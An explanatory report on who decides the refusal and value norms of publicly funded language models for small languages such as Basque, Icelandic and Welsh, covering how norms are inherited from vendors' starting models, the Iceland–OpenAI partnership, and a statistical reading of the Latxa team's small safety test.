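# Who sets the behaviour norms of state-funded language models for small and minority languages

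## What these models are and where their behaviour comes from

A state-funded language model for a small language is a text-generating AI system that a government or public body helps to pay for, usually because commercial developers serve the language poorly. Basque, Welsh, Irish, Icelandic, Swedish and Romansh each have either such a model or a public effort to improve a company's model. Like any chatbot, these systems have *behaviour norms*, which are the rules and tendencies that govern what a model refuses, how it handles contested subjects and how it presents itself. The public body that funds a model may not have chosen any of its norms.

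Latxa is a family of Basque models built largely with public money by HiTZ, the language technology centre of the University of the Basque Country. If Latxa declines, in good Basque, to answer a question about drugs, that refusal may well come from training done outside the Basque Country. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, describe how they built the chat version of Latxa on Llama 3.1 Instruct, a model from the American company Meta. They did no safety training of their own. They expected the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama to carry over into Basque, and their tests suggest that much of that training did.

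Llama is the *starting model* here, the existing model that a team adapts to a new language (papers also call it the backbone). Meta is the *vendor*, a company that makes a starting model or sells access to a finished one. Alibaba, NVIDIA and OpenAI are also vendors.

### How a model is made, and who can put a norm in

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. In *pretraining*, its developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers after each prediction to make the right continuation more likely next time. The result is a *base model*, which can only continue text and may well follow a question with more questions. Whoever gathers and filters the text influences the model's norms by deciding which opinions, manners and taboos appear in it often. This influence is diffuse, and it is hard to trace any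 one habit of the finished model back to a particular document.

*Continued pretraining* repeats pretraining on an existing model, using plain text in the new language. For the early version of Latxa announced in HiTZ's *Latxa* (2024), the team assembled 4.3 million Basque documents, putting quality ahead of quantity. The sources included news sites, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. Deciding which sources are good is an editorial judgement, even when it looks like a routine technical step. A corpus with a lot of newspaper text presumably teaches a model how Basque newspapers write about Basque politics, but it is much less likely to teach the model to decline a request.

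*Instruction tuning* is training on pairs of requests and good answers. It is the first stage at which somebody can write a refusal outright, by making the good answer a polite no. A model that has gone through this and any later training in answering requests is an *instruct model*, and it usually has its maker's refusals built in. The pairs can come from paid writers or from a *teacher model*, a model whose outputs or translations become training data for another model. Latxa's teacher was Llama itself. Sainz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 Instruct generate four million English requests with answers, covering general questions, code, mathematics, arithmetic and translation, and found that one million were enough. They also used the model to filter out examples it rated as poor. They avoided a stronger commercial teacher so that another model's abilities would not muddy the comparison, but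 a side effect is that the behaviour Meta trained into Llama could enter Latxa twice, once through the starting model and once through the examples.

In *preference training*, developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. The judges can be people or an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. LLM judges are also used in testing. The model's norms come partly from the judges' tastes, and probably more from the instructions the judges are given. For Latxa, HiTZ had about 1,680 Basque speakers compare pairs of answers over 14 days, which produced 12,890 preferences. The speakers rated content and language separately, and gave an overall verdict when the two ratings conflicted. HiTZ did not ask them separately whether the model should have answered at all. It published the preferences for others to use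 and left training on them for later.

The last place to set a norm is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a service's operator gives the model before any user writes. The operator can change or remove it in minutes without retraining the model. Operators also choose what a model may look up. *Latxa 3*, a November 2026 report in the Basque-language newspaper Berria on the newest version of Latxa, describes a model that searches the web and the contents of Berria, the broadcaster EITB and Tokikom, a network of local Basque-language media. For a question about a strike or an election, that choice of outlets could affect the answer as much as anything in the training.

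At any of these stages, a team can work from a *value specification*, a written document describing how a model should behave that people use to train, prompt or judge it, such as the Swiss AI Charter. A team without such a document still ends up with norms, but nobody has written them down where speakers of the language could read them and object.

A model has to be tested to find out which norms it follows. The *violation rate*, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The *false refusal rate*, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines. Either number is of little use alone, since a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero.

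### Why small languages borrow

A public body could in principle avoid a vendor's norms by training a model from scratch, but a language the size of Basque has too little text to train one on. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, holds roughly a thousandth as much Basque as English, and Basque ranks about 50th among its languages. Sainz and colleagues note that early attempts to build models from scratch for single low-resource languages struggled for lack of text.

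Instruction data is scarcer still. When the Latxa team began this work, Basque had no large set of requests and answers, either written by hand or generated by machine at decent quality. Eneko Agirre, the director of HiTZ, explained in Orain's *HiTZ has found an innovative way to create chattbots in Basque* (2025) that writing examples by hand is so expensive that only big companies had managed it.

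Training also takes computing power. Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua*, a popular account of the project, estimate that the largest Latxa model would have taken 180 weeks to train on a single graphics processor. They used 256 processors in parallel on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. The later chat model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took about 16,000 processor-hours, which would take under three days on 256 processors. These figures are for adapting a model that Meta had already paid to build. A university centre can get a few days on a supercomputer, but it can't match the vendors' own spending, which Aranberri Monasterio (2026), in *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?*, puts in the billions of dollars.

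Borrowing also gives better results. In the Latxa experiments, models that started from Llama's instruct version beat those that started from its base version, both on benchmarks and in the votes of Basque speakers. So a team that wants the best Basque chatbot for its money has good reason to start from the vendor's finished assistant, which comes with the vendor's choices about what to refuse.

The teams behind Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Switzerland's Apertus trained their models from scratch instead of starting from a vendor's model. Swedish has far more text than Basque, and smaller languages that take this route tend to share a model with others. Apertus covers Romansh alongside a great many larger languages. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, took a similar approach with an earlier model, Caernarfon 3B, which covers English, Welsh, Irish and Scottish Gaelic. Gen AI Hub's *UK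 unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes Caernarfon 3B as the first large language model trained solely on British computers.

### Who pays and who builds

| Case | Language | Public support | Builder | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa | Basque | Basque Government, Spanish ministry, EU recovery funds, European supercomputer time | HiTZ | Llama 2 (2024); Llama 3.1 Instruct (2025); Qwen3.5-4B for one recent small model |
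| UK-LLM | Welsh, with English | Time on public supercomputers | University College London, Bangor University, NVIDIA | NVIDIA's open training data, machine-translated into Welsh |
| UCCIX | Irish | Science Foundation Ireland research grants | University College Cork | Llama 2-13B |
| GPT-SW3 | Swedish and other Nordic languages | National AI centre with state backing | AI Sweden and research partners | Nothing: trained from scratch |
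| Iceland and OpenAI | Icelandic | Government partnership | OpenAI, with the Icelandic company Miðeind | GPT-4, which remains OpenAI's |
| Apertus | Many, including Romansh | Federal universities and the national supercomputer | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Nothing: trained from scratch |

Irish has a second model, Qomhrá, which academic developers also built by training an existing model further in Irish. The Qwen model in the Latxa row comes from Alibaba, and HiTZ's *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B* credits the Basque and Spanish governments as its funders. A Basque public project can therefore switch from an American company's model to a Chinese company's and keep the name Latxa.

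"State-funded" covers several arrangements that give the state different amounts of say. In a direct commission, a government orders a model and can write requirements about its behaviour into the order, though it may not think to do so. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty".

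With a research grant, by contrast, the researchers propose the work and the funder mostly judges its scientific merit. UCCIX was funded this way. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2024) list as their support a research-centre grant and a doctoral training programme from Science Foundation Ireland. That arrangement does not require anyone to decide what an Irish-language chatbot should refuse.

Public computing time is even less like a commission, because whoever allocates it helps decide which models exist but has much less influence over their output. According to HiTZ's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the centre received access to 900,000 processor-hours through EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, for research on large models for European languages with few resources. The report values this access at €2.2 million, equal to nearly half of the centre's €4.61 million budget.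 Regional governments also provide computing time. *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque* (2026) reports that training took place partly at the Basque Government's own data centre.

Latxa has drawn on a Basque Government project, a Spanish ministry, EU recovery money, doctoral grants and EuroHPC computing hours, so no single funder obviously commissioned it. Gen AI Hub describes the Welsh model as a university-led project, running since 2023, that had early access to the Isambard-AI supercomputer and a partnership with NVIDIA, although its announcement by the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, makes it sound like a government commission.

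The sums vary widely. Kayser-Bril gives figures for language resources, such as dictionaries and text collections, rather than for models alone: about €30,000 a year for the Slovak national corpus, close to €1 million a year in Estonia, almost €10 million in Lithuania, and €1 billion over five years for the plan Spain launched in 2022 for Spanish and the country's other languages.

It also matters which state funds a model. Swedish and Icelandic are the main languages of their countries, so the government that funds a model answers to an electorate that mostly speaks the language. Basque and Welsh are minority languages within larger states. The roughly 850,000 Welsh speakers in Wales are a small part of the electorate that chooses a British government. Kayser-Bril suggests that Spain's funding for Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may partly serve to one-up independence-minded regional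 governments. That is a guess at motive, but it shows why a state can fund a model that the language's speakers did not choose. Irish and Romansh fit neither group neatly, because each has national status in a country where most people use another language in daily life.

### Fluency, cultural knowledge and norms

Calling a model "local" may mean that it writes the language well, gives accurate information about the place, or behaves as people there think it should. The Latxa results show how separate these qualities are.

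A model can be fluent in Basque but weaker in general knowledge, and knowledge of Basque culture is separate from both. The best of the Llama 2-based models that HiTZ released in 2024 beat GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on Basque language-proficiency exams but lost to it on reading comprehension and knowledge. Sainz and colleagues tested cultural knowledge with BertaQA, a quiz with one set of questions on Basque culture and another on global topics. Before any adaptation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 85% of the global questions correctly in English, but only 57% of those on Basque culture. Both sets were in English, so weak Basque can't explain the gap. After training that included the Basque corpus, the model's score on the Basque culture questions rose to 75% in English and from 54% to 78% in Basque, where it was slightly above GPT-4o.

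Training on Basque text improved the model's Basque and its knowledge of the Basque Country. Nobody designed the text to teach behaviour norms, and the team relied on Llama for those. The model can therefore write good Basque, answer questions about Basque culture and still follow Meta's rules on what to refuse. Poor fluency can also look like good behaviour. The small unadapted Llama produced few unsafe answers in Basque, which the team attributed to its limited understanding of the instructions.

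The public case for Latxa tends to conflate fluency, cultural knowledge and norms. Berria presents Latxa 3 as having a local viewpoint because its makers trained it on content from and about the Basque Country. That is good evidence of cultural knowledge but rather weak evidence about norms. Aranberri Monasterio, who writes of Latxa's developers as colleagues, argues more carefully that Latxa lets Basque speakers decide for themselves where to put the effort. She doubts that anyone in Silicon Valley worries that ChatGPT mishandles *hitano*, the familiar form of address in Basque, or fails to suggest climbing Mount Gorbeia on New Year's Day. The climb is a matter of culture. Hitano is partly a matter of fluency, since a model has to get the verb forms right, but whether a machine should speak to a stranger that way is a question about norms that a vendor is unlikely ever to have considered.

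She most wants Latxa to translate better, and she would give it dictionaries and the rules of the Basque language academy to improve it. Choosing priorities like these is real control over a model, but a team could do so without changing any of the refusal behaviour set by the vendor.

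## Improving a company's model instead of building one: Iceland and OpenAI

A government that wants a good chatbot in its language can try to persuade a vendor to improve a product people already use, instead of paying someone to build a new one. Iceland did this in 2023, when it became OpenAI's partner in improving the Icelandic of GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Icelanders contributed weeks of unpaid work and, later, a large body of text collected with public money. The model's Icelandic improved, but OpenAI continued to decide what the model refuses.

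### How the partnership came about

In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, and its minister of culture and business affairs, Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, led a delegation to American technology companies. In San Francisco they met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They could offer text collections, voice recordings and software from a national language technology programme, all under licences that let any company use them free of charge. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, 2024) puts direct state funding for the earlier programme at ISK 1,713 million over 2018–2022, with about ISK 542 million more from a research fund. Together that is around €16 million.

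The Government of Iceland announced the partnership on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI presented GPT-4. Its press release, *Head start for Icelandic*, described Icelandic as the first language other than English to feature in the model's development. OpenAI was running six special development projects around GPT-4's release, and this was the only one about a nation's language. Both sides also hoped to learn how much effort a small language needs, so that others could copy the method.

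The Icelandic ministry funded the language programme and made the connection with OpenAI. Almannarómur, a private non-profit language technology centre, managed the programme for the ministry and promoted its results to foreign companies, with one employee working on it. Miðeind, a language technology company in Reykjavík, did the technical work with OpenAI and recruited the 40 volunteers who helped to train the model. Miðeind also planned to run its own voice assistant, Embla, on GPT-4, so the Icelanders who worked most closely with OpenAI were also its prospective customers. That was not improper, and few organisations knew more about computing in Icelandic. However, none of the three bodies had the job of deciding how a chatbot should behave.

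### What the volunteers corrected

Miðeind had already tried to improve OpenAI's GPT-3 by training it on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but found the results disappointing. For GPT-4 the partners used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. *Government of Iceland*, a case study on OpenAI's website, describes the procedure. A volunteer gives the model a prompt, the model produces four possible answers, and the volunteer picks the best one and edits it into an ideal answer. OpenAI then uses the choices and the edited answers for further training.

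OpenAI reports that this method produces results with just 100 examples. If so, even a very small language community could use it. But the company supports the claim with a few sample answers and gives no test scores.

It lists three faults in GPT-4 that the volunteers were there to fix: grammatical errors, "translationese" (phrasing that sounds translated from English), and factual errors about Icelandic culture. Donald Duck's Icelandic name is one cultural fact that some models got wrong. GPT-3 made up a name that means roughly Donald the Fool, and ChatGPT answered that the name is the same as in English. GPT-4 correctly answered Andrés Önd.

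In another sample, which comes closer to a question of norms, someone asked GPT-4 whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outdoors in a pram. The answer was that they do, with an explanation of why parents like the practice and advice to watch the weather and dress the child warmly enough. In many countries a parent would expect a sterner answer. The corrected version that OpenAI published changes only the grammar and spelling, for instance by making the adjectives agree with the Icelandic word for wind, presumably because an Icelander would find nothing wrong with the advice.

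If the model had lectured the parent instead, a volunteer could have rewritten the lecture, so the method was capable of carrying Icelandic norms into GPT-4. Some preferences about tone may well have got in this way. But neither OpenAI nor the Icelandic government mentions refusals or values among the things the volunteers were to correct. To find out what Icelanders think a chatbot should refuse, Miðeind would have needed to include prompts that a model might refuse and to ask the volunteers whether it should have answered. (HiTZ's far larger collection of Basque preferences didn't ask that separately either.)

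After the first round of training, Iceland's main contribution was text. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, reports that by September 2024 OpenAI had received access to more than 4 billion words of good Icelandic and to benchmarks for measuring progress. The company used Icelandic text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to that point. Scores on Miðeind's benchmarks improved gradually with each update.

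Miðeind also found a problem in how the models split text into tokens. A model's token vocabulary is fixed before training, and one drawn mostly from English breaks Icelandic words into many small pieces, which makes the model slower, more expensive and less accurate in Icelandic. The ministry says Miðeind's exchanges with OpenAI's developers helped improve later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. This is the best evidence that Icelanders influenced how OpenAI builds its models. The request was also easy for OpenAI to accept, since a better vocabulary helps it in dozens of other markets.

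### What the ministry asked for on values

*The Icelandic Approach*, which the ministry wrote with Almannarómur and Miðeind, describes the lessons learned. Work on multilingual models had so far concentrated on linguistic ability, and the ministry wanted it to also cover local culture and history, as well as biases and toxic language specific to each community. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked who discovered America might answer Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and Christopher Columbus in English. The ministry doesn't conclude that the answer should always depend on the language, since very different cultures can share one.

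It also asked developers to verify that general safety limits, such as those on bomb-making instructions, work as well in smaller languages as in English. The request is sensible, but it would only apply the vendor's existing norms more evenly across languages.

The ministry went further on toxic speech, preparing a campaign in which the public would help identify bias and toxicity in Icelandic text and so have a say in what models should learn to avoid. It wrote that such decisions "should ideally not be left up to tech companies alone." This cautious statement is the closest the Icelandic government came to claiming a share in setting the norms. The ministry reported no promise from OpenAI to train on the public's judgements. Its main proposals were an international project with companies, governments and bodies such as UNESCO, and benchmarks for bias and toxicity in many languages. A benchmark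 can show that a model treats an Icelandic slur as harmless, but the vendor would still decide whether to act on the result.

The 2024–2026 language technology programme has the same emphasis. The steering group that wrote it consulted a working group of 12 representatives from companies, universities, ministries and other organisations. Most of the programme's long list of core projects concerns text collections, speech, translation and grammar checking, as one would expect from a programme designed to keep a language in use. The list also includes data for measuring bias, such as gender bias, and work to reduce bias in models, but it has no project on refusals.

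### Who holds the norms

OpenAI writes the Model Spec, the public value specification that governs how its models should behave in Icelandic and every other language. The company published the first version in May 2024, more than a year after the Icelandic volunteers began their work, and revised it in October 2026. In the current version, OpenAI instructs its models to serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that the company sets.

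Neither the Icelandic government's accounts of the partnership nor OpenAI's case study mentions Icelanders helping to write these rules. *The Icelandic Approach* came out four months after the first Model Spec and discusses who should decide what counts as toxic speech, but doesn't mention the Spec. Icelandic officials may have commented on the rules in private, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore their comments.

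An Icelandic company that builds a service on an OpenAI model controls some of the service's norms. Through the system prompt, the company can set the tone, limit the subjects the service covers and specify when it should refer a user to a human. The company can't override the limits that OpenAI gives priority over its customers' instructions.

One advantage of the Model Spec is that anyone can read it. An Icelander who thinks that ChatGPT wrongly refused a request can look up the rule and dispute it. Icelanders still don't control the norms. A team that adapts an open model can change that model's norms, but may not know what they are.

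### What Iceland gains and gives up

The best argument for Iceland's choice is that it reaches more people. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who headed Almannarómur during the partnership, told OpenAI that building software locally was not enough, and that Icelandic had to get into the applications people use every day. The argument also applies to norms. If most Icelanders use ChatGPT anyway, a national model with carefully chosen norms would affect few of their conversations.

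Cost is another reason to improve an existing model rather than build one. For 2024–2026 the steering group proposed at least ISK 100 million a year for core projects, 60 million for grants to put the technology to use, 40 million for maintenance, and 85 million for Almannarómur to run it all. The total of ISK 285 million a year, or about €2 million, has to cover speech, translation and everything else. A leading model costs far more than that to train. Even so, the working group did not agree on whether Iceland should keep developing its own tools from scratch when adapting foreign ones might be cheaper and more effective.

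The case for this approach on quality is good but incomplete. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in Icelandic, but the evidence for how much the partnership contributed comes from the partners themselves. Grammar was still a problem in 2025, when *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) described a translation system that uses several stages of prompting to deal with the grammatical errors of current language models. Miðeind was correcting the models from the outside, with a method available to any customer.

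The drawback of this approach is Iceland's lack of control. The steering group acknowledged that there is "no way to ensure that companies will adopt Icelandic language technology," although most are open to it if it takes little effort or expense. Google had not even told the Icelanders whether it used their publicly funded resources to update its Icelandic voice.

Iceland's licensing policy weakened its position further. The government released its resources under permissive licences because it wanted as many companies as possible to use them, but a company that can take the data for free need not promise anything in return. The Writers' Union of Iceland got better terms because its members owned manuscripts that the programme needed and did not yet have. The union agreed that these could go into the text collections only in fragments of about 500 words, in random order, and by default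 without the authors' names, so that a model could not reproduce whole books or imitate a named author.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 (its trained parameters) to itself, so Icelanders can't retrain the model, run it on their own computers or keep a copy. If OpenAI withdraws a version, they lose access to it, and the published accounts of the partnership mention no right to go on using an earlier one. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came out within 14 months of each other. A ministry that wanted to know how OpenAI's models refuse requests in Icelandic would have had to test three times in that period, and it could have reported the behaviour it found but not changed it.

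Iceland, with 400,000 people, can't dictate terms to OpenAI, but it has some bargaining power before it hands over its data. It could ask for tests of which requests the model refuses in Icelandic, with published results, notice before a model changes, and a named contact who must answer complaints about particular refusals. These terms wouldn't require much of OpenAI, and the government could easily check whether OpenAI had complied.

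### Wales, Poland and Iceland's second thoughts

Wales made a similar arrangement a year after Iceland. The Welsh Government (2024) announced a data partnership with OpenAI in June 2024 to improve how AI works in Welsh. Government Technology's *Government forms partnership to teach ChatGPT Welsh* reported that the partners planned to build open data archives and improve the linguistic performance of AI models. These aims concerned language, as they did in Iceland.

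The Welsh Government (2025) has posted later developments on a page of updates that it opened in 2025. On 7 July 2026 the minister for education and the Welsh language told the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that she was writing to big technology companies to discuss the next steps, including advances in AI. She gave bilingual transcription in Microsoft Teams as her example of success. Her letters may lead to meetings, but they don't oblige the companies to do anything.

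The Welsh government has also partnered with Cosine, a British AI company, to improve the Welsh of its Lumen model. The government's role is to point Cosine to publicly available data and resources. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) lists the institutions helping to design a "fully sovereign" British model, including BAE Systems, HSBC, BT and the Alan Turing Institute, but no Welsh-language body. The government is also funding Bangor University to improve Welsh data and AI models in 2026–27. The university worked on the UK-LLM model for Welsh, which its *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) links to the Welsh government's goal of a million speakers by 2050.

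Poland's agreement with OpenAI does cover safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute*, reports that OpenAI and NASK, a state research institute, will test advanced AI systems together, look for weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. The agreement shows that a government can raise the subject with OpenAI, but Polish has about a hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic, so a smaller country might not get the same offer. A public institute that tests a vendor's safeguards also has no vote on what they should protect against.

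The debate in Iceland has moved towards doing more domestically. The national AI action plan, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind 2025-2027* (Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education, 2025), includes better guidance for public bodies that use AI. According to a government consultation document, the plan also provides for a central institution for AI and language technology, and stresses domestic solutions and the use of Icelandic data in language models.

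In March 2026 the minister, Logi Einarsson, defined AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, host and influence the technology. The OpenAI partnership gave Iceland some influence but didn't let it develop or host a model. Hafsteinn Einarsson (2026) took up that definition in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan*, published by the news outlet Vísir, and argued that Iceland need not buy its AI sovereignty from abroad. Arnþórsson (2026), in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, called public data a national resource and wanted the state to create its own language model.

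In October 2026, a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, some of them on language technology (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026). Magnússon (2026), in *Gervigreind, til góðs?*, quotes the group's aim of using AI to improve life in Iceland, in Icelandic and on the country's own terms. If those terms are to cover what a chatbot refuses to do, someone in Iceland will have to write the rules for refusals.

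### TrustLLM, the publicly funded alternative

Icelanders have also helped build a model with public money. TrustLLM is a European Union research project to develop a large language model for the Germanic languages, especially the smaller ones. The University of Iceland (2023) announced that it and Miðeind were among the project's 11 partners from across northern Europe. The others include AI Sweden, which led the work on GPT-SW3, the Alexandra Institute in Denmark and the Fraunhofer Society in Germany. The project started on 1 November 2023 with €7 million for three years, of which about €1.4 million went to the two Icelandic partners. Miðeind was thus helping to improve OpenAI's models while also helping to build an alternative to them, which is a reasonable hedge for a small company and perhaps for Iceland.

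Unlike the work with the GPT-4 volunteers, TrustLLM covered the model's behaviour from the start. Miðeind listed reliable output and the reduction of bias and "undesirable responses" among its goals, along with good performance from little training data and lower energy use. The TrustLLM partners decide which responses are undesirable, so Icelanders were among those who could make that decision, as they never were at OpenAI. They shared it with institutions from several larger countries, and Icelanders might not choose quite the same definition of an undesirable answer as Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime.

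## Choosing the starting model and inheriting its refusals

Most teams working on a small language don't have OpenAI's attention or TrustLLM's budget, so they download an open model and adapt it. Vendors often publish both a base and an instruct version of a model, and only the instruct version comes with its maker's refusals. The version a team picks therefore affects what the finished model will refuse, even if the team picks it for other reasons.

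### Why the Latxa team started from the instruct version

Sainz and colleagues trained 17 small versions of Latxa, each with 8 billion parameters, to find the best combination of starting model and training data. The starting model was Llama 3.1 base, the same model after further training on Basque text, or Llama 3.1 Instruct. The training data was drawn from the Basque corpus, English examples of requests and answers, and Basque translations of those examples.

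When both versions were trained on the Basque corpus and the English examples, the instruct version averaged 64.2% on the Basque benchmarks and the base version 60.9%. With Basque examples instead of English ones, the instruct version led by almost five points.

This result was not obvious in advance, because earlier research had found that an English base model trained on examples sampled from Llama Instruct ends up roughly as good as Llama Instruct itself. The same method fell short for Basque. Sainz and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but Meta put far more effort into training its instruct model than a university can, and a million sampled examples probably recover only part of what that training achieved.

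A Basque team also cannot repeat Meta's training with different refusals, because it lacks the data. Ixa's *Scaling LLM Alignment for Low Resource Languages*, a project description from the Basque research group behind Latxa, notes that Llama 3's instruction and alignment data are proprietary. The project had 128,000 processor-hours of public computing time, a generous grant for a university, but more computing time would not have given it access to those data.

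Models built on the base version improved in English and Spanish as they learned Basque, whereas those built on the instruct version lost some ability in both. Even so, when trained on the Basque corpus and English examples, the model built on the instruct version remained ahead in all three languages.

HiTZ built its 70-billion-parameter model with the recipe that had done best in preliminary benchmarks. Refusals apparently played no part in the decision.

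### The safety test

Sainz and colleagues did no safety training of their own. They wrote 50 prompts in Basque to check whether Meta's safety training had carried over, and translated them into English to test a model in both languages. The set followed XSTest, an English test that mixes clearly harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Three annotators read the answers and agreed on about 97% of the answers to harmful prompts and all of the answers to harmless ones.

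The prompts covered self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. Hardly anyone would object to inheriting Meta's refusal to help with child exploitation, but people disagree more about drugs and explicit content. Terrorism is a delicate subject in the Basque Country, where the armed group ETA was active for about half a century. A pupil who asks about ETA for a history essay needs an answer, and a rule written in California may not allow one. The team published only overall rates, which don't show how the models handled each subject.

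The team also measured social bias with a multiple-choice test that *BBQ* (2021) introduced for stereotypes common in the United States. A short text might mention an older and a younger colleague facing a new computer system, and the question might ask which of them couldn't cope. If the text doesn't indicate who struggled, the right answer is that one can't tell. If it does, the right answer is that person, whether or not this fits the stereotype. The score is the share of right answers, and a model guessing among the three options would get about 33%. HiTZ used an existing Basque adaptation, BasqBBQ. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) describes similar versions made since then for Spanish and Catalan, Spain's two largest languages.

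| Model | Violation rate, Basque | Violation rate, English | False refusal rate, Basque | False refusal rate, English | BBQ score, Basque | BBQ score, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Llama Instruct, unadapted | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 71.0 | 87.7 |
| 8B, adapted from Llama Instruct | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| 8B, adapted from Llama base | 44% | 20% | 0% | 4% | 51.7 | 72.4 |
| 70B, Llama Instruct, unadapted | 20% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 84.9 | 95.3 |
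| 70B, adapted from Llama Instruct | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85.3 | 94.4 |

The team concluded that much of Meta's training had transferred. The fairest test of this is to compare the two adapted 8B models, which were trained on the same Basque corpus and the same type of English examples. The model built on the instruct version gave unsafe answers to 24% of the harmful Basque prompts, compared with 44% for the model built on the base version.

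### How much 25 prompts can prove

The paper's appendix gives the total number of prompts, 50, but not how many were harmful. All the violation rates are multiples of 4%, and a rate of exactly 4% is possible only if the number of harmful prompts is a multiple of 25. Some of the 50 were harmless, so there must have been 25 of each.

The violation rate of 24% therefore means 6 unsafe answers, and 44% means 11. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from about 12% to 43% for the model built on the instruct version and from about 27% to 63% for the one built on the base version. If the two models had the same true violation rate, a gap of at least five prompts would still turn up in about 23% of such tests.

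That calculation is a little unfair to HiTZ, since both models answered the same prompts and a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive. But even in the best case for HiTZ, where the model built on the base version failed on every prompt the other model failed on and five more, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. The test therefore suggests, but does not establish, that refusals are inherited from the starting model.

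The false refusal rates are just as uncertain. Zero wrong refusals out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which Basque users would notice.

The bias scores are better evidence, because BBQ has many more questions. The model built on the instruct version scored 19 points higher in Basque than the one built on the base version. BBQ also tests reading, so a model that is worse at reading would score lower whatever its biases. But on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the gap between these two models in Basque was only seven points. Reading ability probably explains part of the gap in the bias scores, and the rest presumably comes from Meta's training.

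### Why the small unadapted model looked safe

Sainz and colleagues attribute the 8B Llama Instruct's low initial violation rate in Basque, 8% in the table, to poor comprehension. The model gave inconsistent answers, which were harmless even when the requests were not. The rise to 24% after it was taught Basque is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the training made the model more dangerous in that language.

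The model seems to have been weak mainly at writing Basque. It got 74% of the Belebele questions right in Basque, not far below the adapted model's 80%, but picking one of four options is much easier than explaining something in good Basque.

A test in Hausa, a West African language, shows the same effect in an extreme form. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used Google's Gemini to label each answer either safe or unsafe. Gemini labelled every answer safe, but rated 96% of them as low-quality Hausa. The researchers read some of the answers and found that many didn't address the prompt. The model wasn't much help with harmless requests either.

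A public body that looked only at violation rates could conclude that the worst model was the safest. It could also blame a local team for removing safeguards when the team had only taught the model to write.

### What the model forgot in English

Adapting the 8B model to Basque seems to have removed some of the refusals that Meta had trained into it. In English, the unadapted model gave an unsafe answer to 1 of the 25 harmful prompts, and the adapted model to 4. Both understand English well, so poor comprehension can't explain the difference.

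This kind of loss happens because training on new material changes the parameters that hold what a model learned before, and the model tends to lose whatever the new material doesn't reinforce. HiTZ included English examples partly to limit this, but they covered tasks such as code and translation, and few are likely to have contained a refusal. The model's average on the English benchmarks also fell by nearly three points.

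Three extra unsafe answers are weak evidence on their own, but other researchers have found similar losses. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, cites experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training an aligned model on a new language weakened its safeguards even though the training data were harmless. A team can therefore weaken a vendor's refusals without meaning to.

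Unlike the small model, the 70B model gave fewer unsafe answers after adaptation. Before adaptation, it gave unsafe answers to 5 of the 25 harmful prompts in Basque and 2 in English, perhaps because its Basque was good enough to help with a request but not to identify reliably which requests to refuse. Afterwards, it gave 1 unsafe answer in each language. The difference is again only a few prompts. If it is real, Basque training extended Meta's refusals to Basque in the large model but weakened some of them in the small one. A larger model may have more capacity to learn a language without overwriting its earlier training, but HiTZ didn't test that explanation.

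### Adding a vendor's training to a language model

A team can also start from the base version and add the vendor's training afterwards, by arithmetic. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, tried this at Orai, a Basque language technology centre. Their method needs three sets of parameters: the vendor's base model, its instruct model, and the base model after continued pretraining in the new language. They subtract the base model from the instruct model, which leaves the changes that the vendor's later training made:

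ΔW = W_instruct − W_base

They then add those changes to the language-adapted model:

W_new = W_adapted + α · ΔW

Here W stands for all of a model's parameters, and α sets how much of the vendor's training to add, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The addition involves no training. Continued pretraining takes the most computing time, at 512 processor-hours for Basque and 534 for Welsh, or less than three days each on the team's eight processors.

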